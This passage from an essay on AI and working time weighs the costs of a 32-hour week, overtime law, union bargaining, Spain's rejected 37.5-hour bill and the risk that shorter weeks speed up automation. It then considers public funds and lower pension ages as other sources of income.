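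The strength of this objection depends heavily on how quickly hours are cut. Paying the same for 32 hours as for 40 without raising labour costs per unit of output requires a 25% rise in productivity. At the recent American rate of 2.1% a year, productivity would rise by about 9% in four years, enough for a week of about 37 hours. To reach 32 hours in that time, employers would have to accept lower profits, raise prices or get more work out of each hour, unless AI pushed productivity growth to 5.7% a year. Spread over ten years, the same cut would need growth of only about 2.3% a year, though workers would get no real raise in their weekly pay during that time. Schor also expects a slower change. Sataua cites her estimate that AI could let 35 million American workers, 28% of the workforce, move to 32 hours within a decade.

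The bill covers only employees who qualify for overtime. Most hourly workers do, but only 8% of full-time salaried workers qualify on salary alone, down from nearly 63% in 1975, according to *Takano, Adams, Sanders Reintroduce Restoring Overtime Pay Act* (2026), from Rep. Mark Takano's office. AI currently saves the most time for well-educated professionals, many of whom the law wouldn't cover unless Congress also extended overtime rights to more workers.

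NDTV's *OpenAI Proposes Four-Day Workweek To Harness AI Productivity Gains* quotes an April 2026 proposal by OpenAI to encourage employers and unions to run voluntary trials of 32-hour weeks with no loss of pay, while holding output and service levels constant. The saved hours would then become a permanently shorter week, paid time off or both. Employers would face little extra cost if output did stay constant, but those who preferred more output could decline to take part. In *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

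Some unions have won shorter hours without a new law. Labor Notes' *Labor's Answer to A.I.?* urges unions to bargain for a four-day week and describes smaller victories, such as 36-hour weeks and a paid day off every other week. The United Auto Workers demanded a 32-hour week in their 2023 strike but didn't get it. According to Schor, IG Metall later won its demand for a 32-hour week in negotiations covering 68,000 German workers.

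Spain shows how hard it can be to pass even a small legal change. On 6 May 2025, the government sent parliament a bill to cut the maximum working week from 40 hours to 37.5 (Government of Spain, 2025). The bill would also have protected pay, required digital time records and given employees a right to disconnect outside working hours (Garcia, 2025, *New draft billed approved by the government on working time*). The conservative People's Party, the right-wing Vox and the Catalan party Junts voted it down in the lower house on 10 September (Catalan News, 2025, *Congress rejects reducing workweek to 37.5 hours*). The labour minister, Yolanda Díaz, promised to bring it back (Reuters, *Spain's parliament kills shorter work week bill in blow to government*).

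Collective agreements had already brought the average Spanish week close to 38 hours, so the 37.5-hour limit would have shortened it by only about half an hour, though it would have mattered more to people without a good agreement. Particle.news' *Spain's 37.5-Hour Workweek Stalls in Congress as Mexico Confirms Gradual Shift* contrasts the limit's defeat in Congress with Mexico's plan to reach a 40-hour week by 2030. Moving in stages gives employers time to pay for shorter hours out of productivity growth.

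### When a shorter week speeds up automation

A shorter week at the same weekly pay makes people more expensive relative to machines. Suppose 40 hours of a clerk's work cost $1,000 and AI could do the same work for $1,100, so her employer keeps her. If the law then cuts her week to 32 hours at full pay, 40 hours of human work cost $1,250, and the employer saves $150 by using AI. The law causes this switch only if AI costs between $1,000 and $1,250, because below $1,000 AI would have replaced her anyway.

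How much earlier the clerk loses her job because of the shorter week depends on how fast AI gets cheaper. If its cost falls by 10% a year, she is replaced about two years earlier, the time it takes the cost to fall from $1,250 to $1,000. If the cost halves every year, she is replaced only about four months earlier. A faster fall in cost therefore reduces the shorter week's effect on when she loses her job, but it also leaves her less time to enjoy the extra day off.

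There are signs of such replacement in Portugal. *Working Hour Reform, Labor Demand and Productivity* finds that establishments in capital-intensive industries reduced employment after the 1996 cut in hours without losing sales. The overall effect on job growth was modest, but 1990s machines could replace far fewer office tasks than AI can. Governments could offset the incentive to automate by taxing machines or subsidising shorter weeks. They could also let weekly pay fall with hours, but the clerk would then earn $800 a week instead of $1,000.

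### When employers no longer need the hours

Limits on working time can't give workers both leisure and a decent income if employers can replace them entirely. In the earlier example, AI cut the pay for a 40-hour week from 100 to 50, so households that needed 75 to live had to work 60 hours. A 32-hour limit would cut their income to 40. Employers would have no reason to raise hourly pay, because machines could do the remaining work at the same cost.

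Paid leave, overtime premiums and the right to reduce hours help only people who have a job with adequate pay. For everyone else, income has to come from owning capital or from transfers. OpenAI's wider proposals include taxes on automated labour, payments to citizens and a public wealth fund that AI companies would help to finance (The Next Web, 2026). Sanders has proposed a government fund that would own half of the AI companies.

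A fund would have to be very large to replace wages. Norway's holds more than $300,000 per person, and the government aims to spend about 3% of it a year, or roughly $9,000 per person. Paying every American $1,000 a month at the same rate would take a fund of $400,000 per person. If AI raised returns enough for a fund to safely pay out 10% a year, it would need only $120,000 per person. Judging by studies of cash payments, people would use some of this money to work less.

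The pension age could adapt best of the older policies, because pensioners don't need an employer. A government could lower it from 67 to 60 and later to 50 as demand for labour fell, until the pension became something close to a basic income. But many countries pay for pensions by taxing wages, and that revenue would shrink just as more people retired. To keep lowering the age, they would have to tax capital or consumption instead, or build up a public fund before wages fell.
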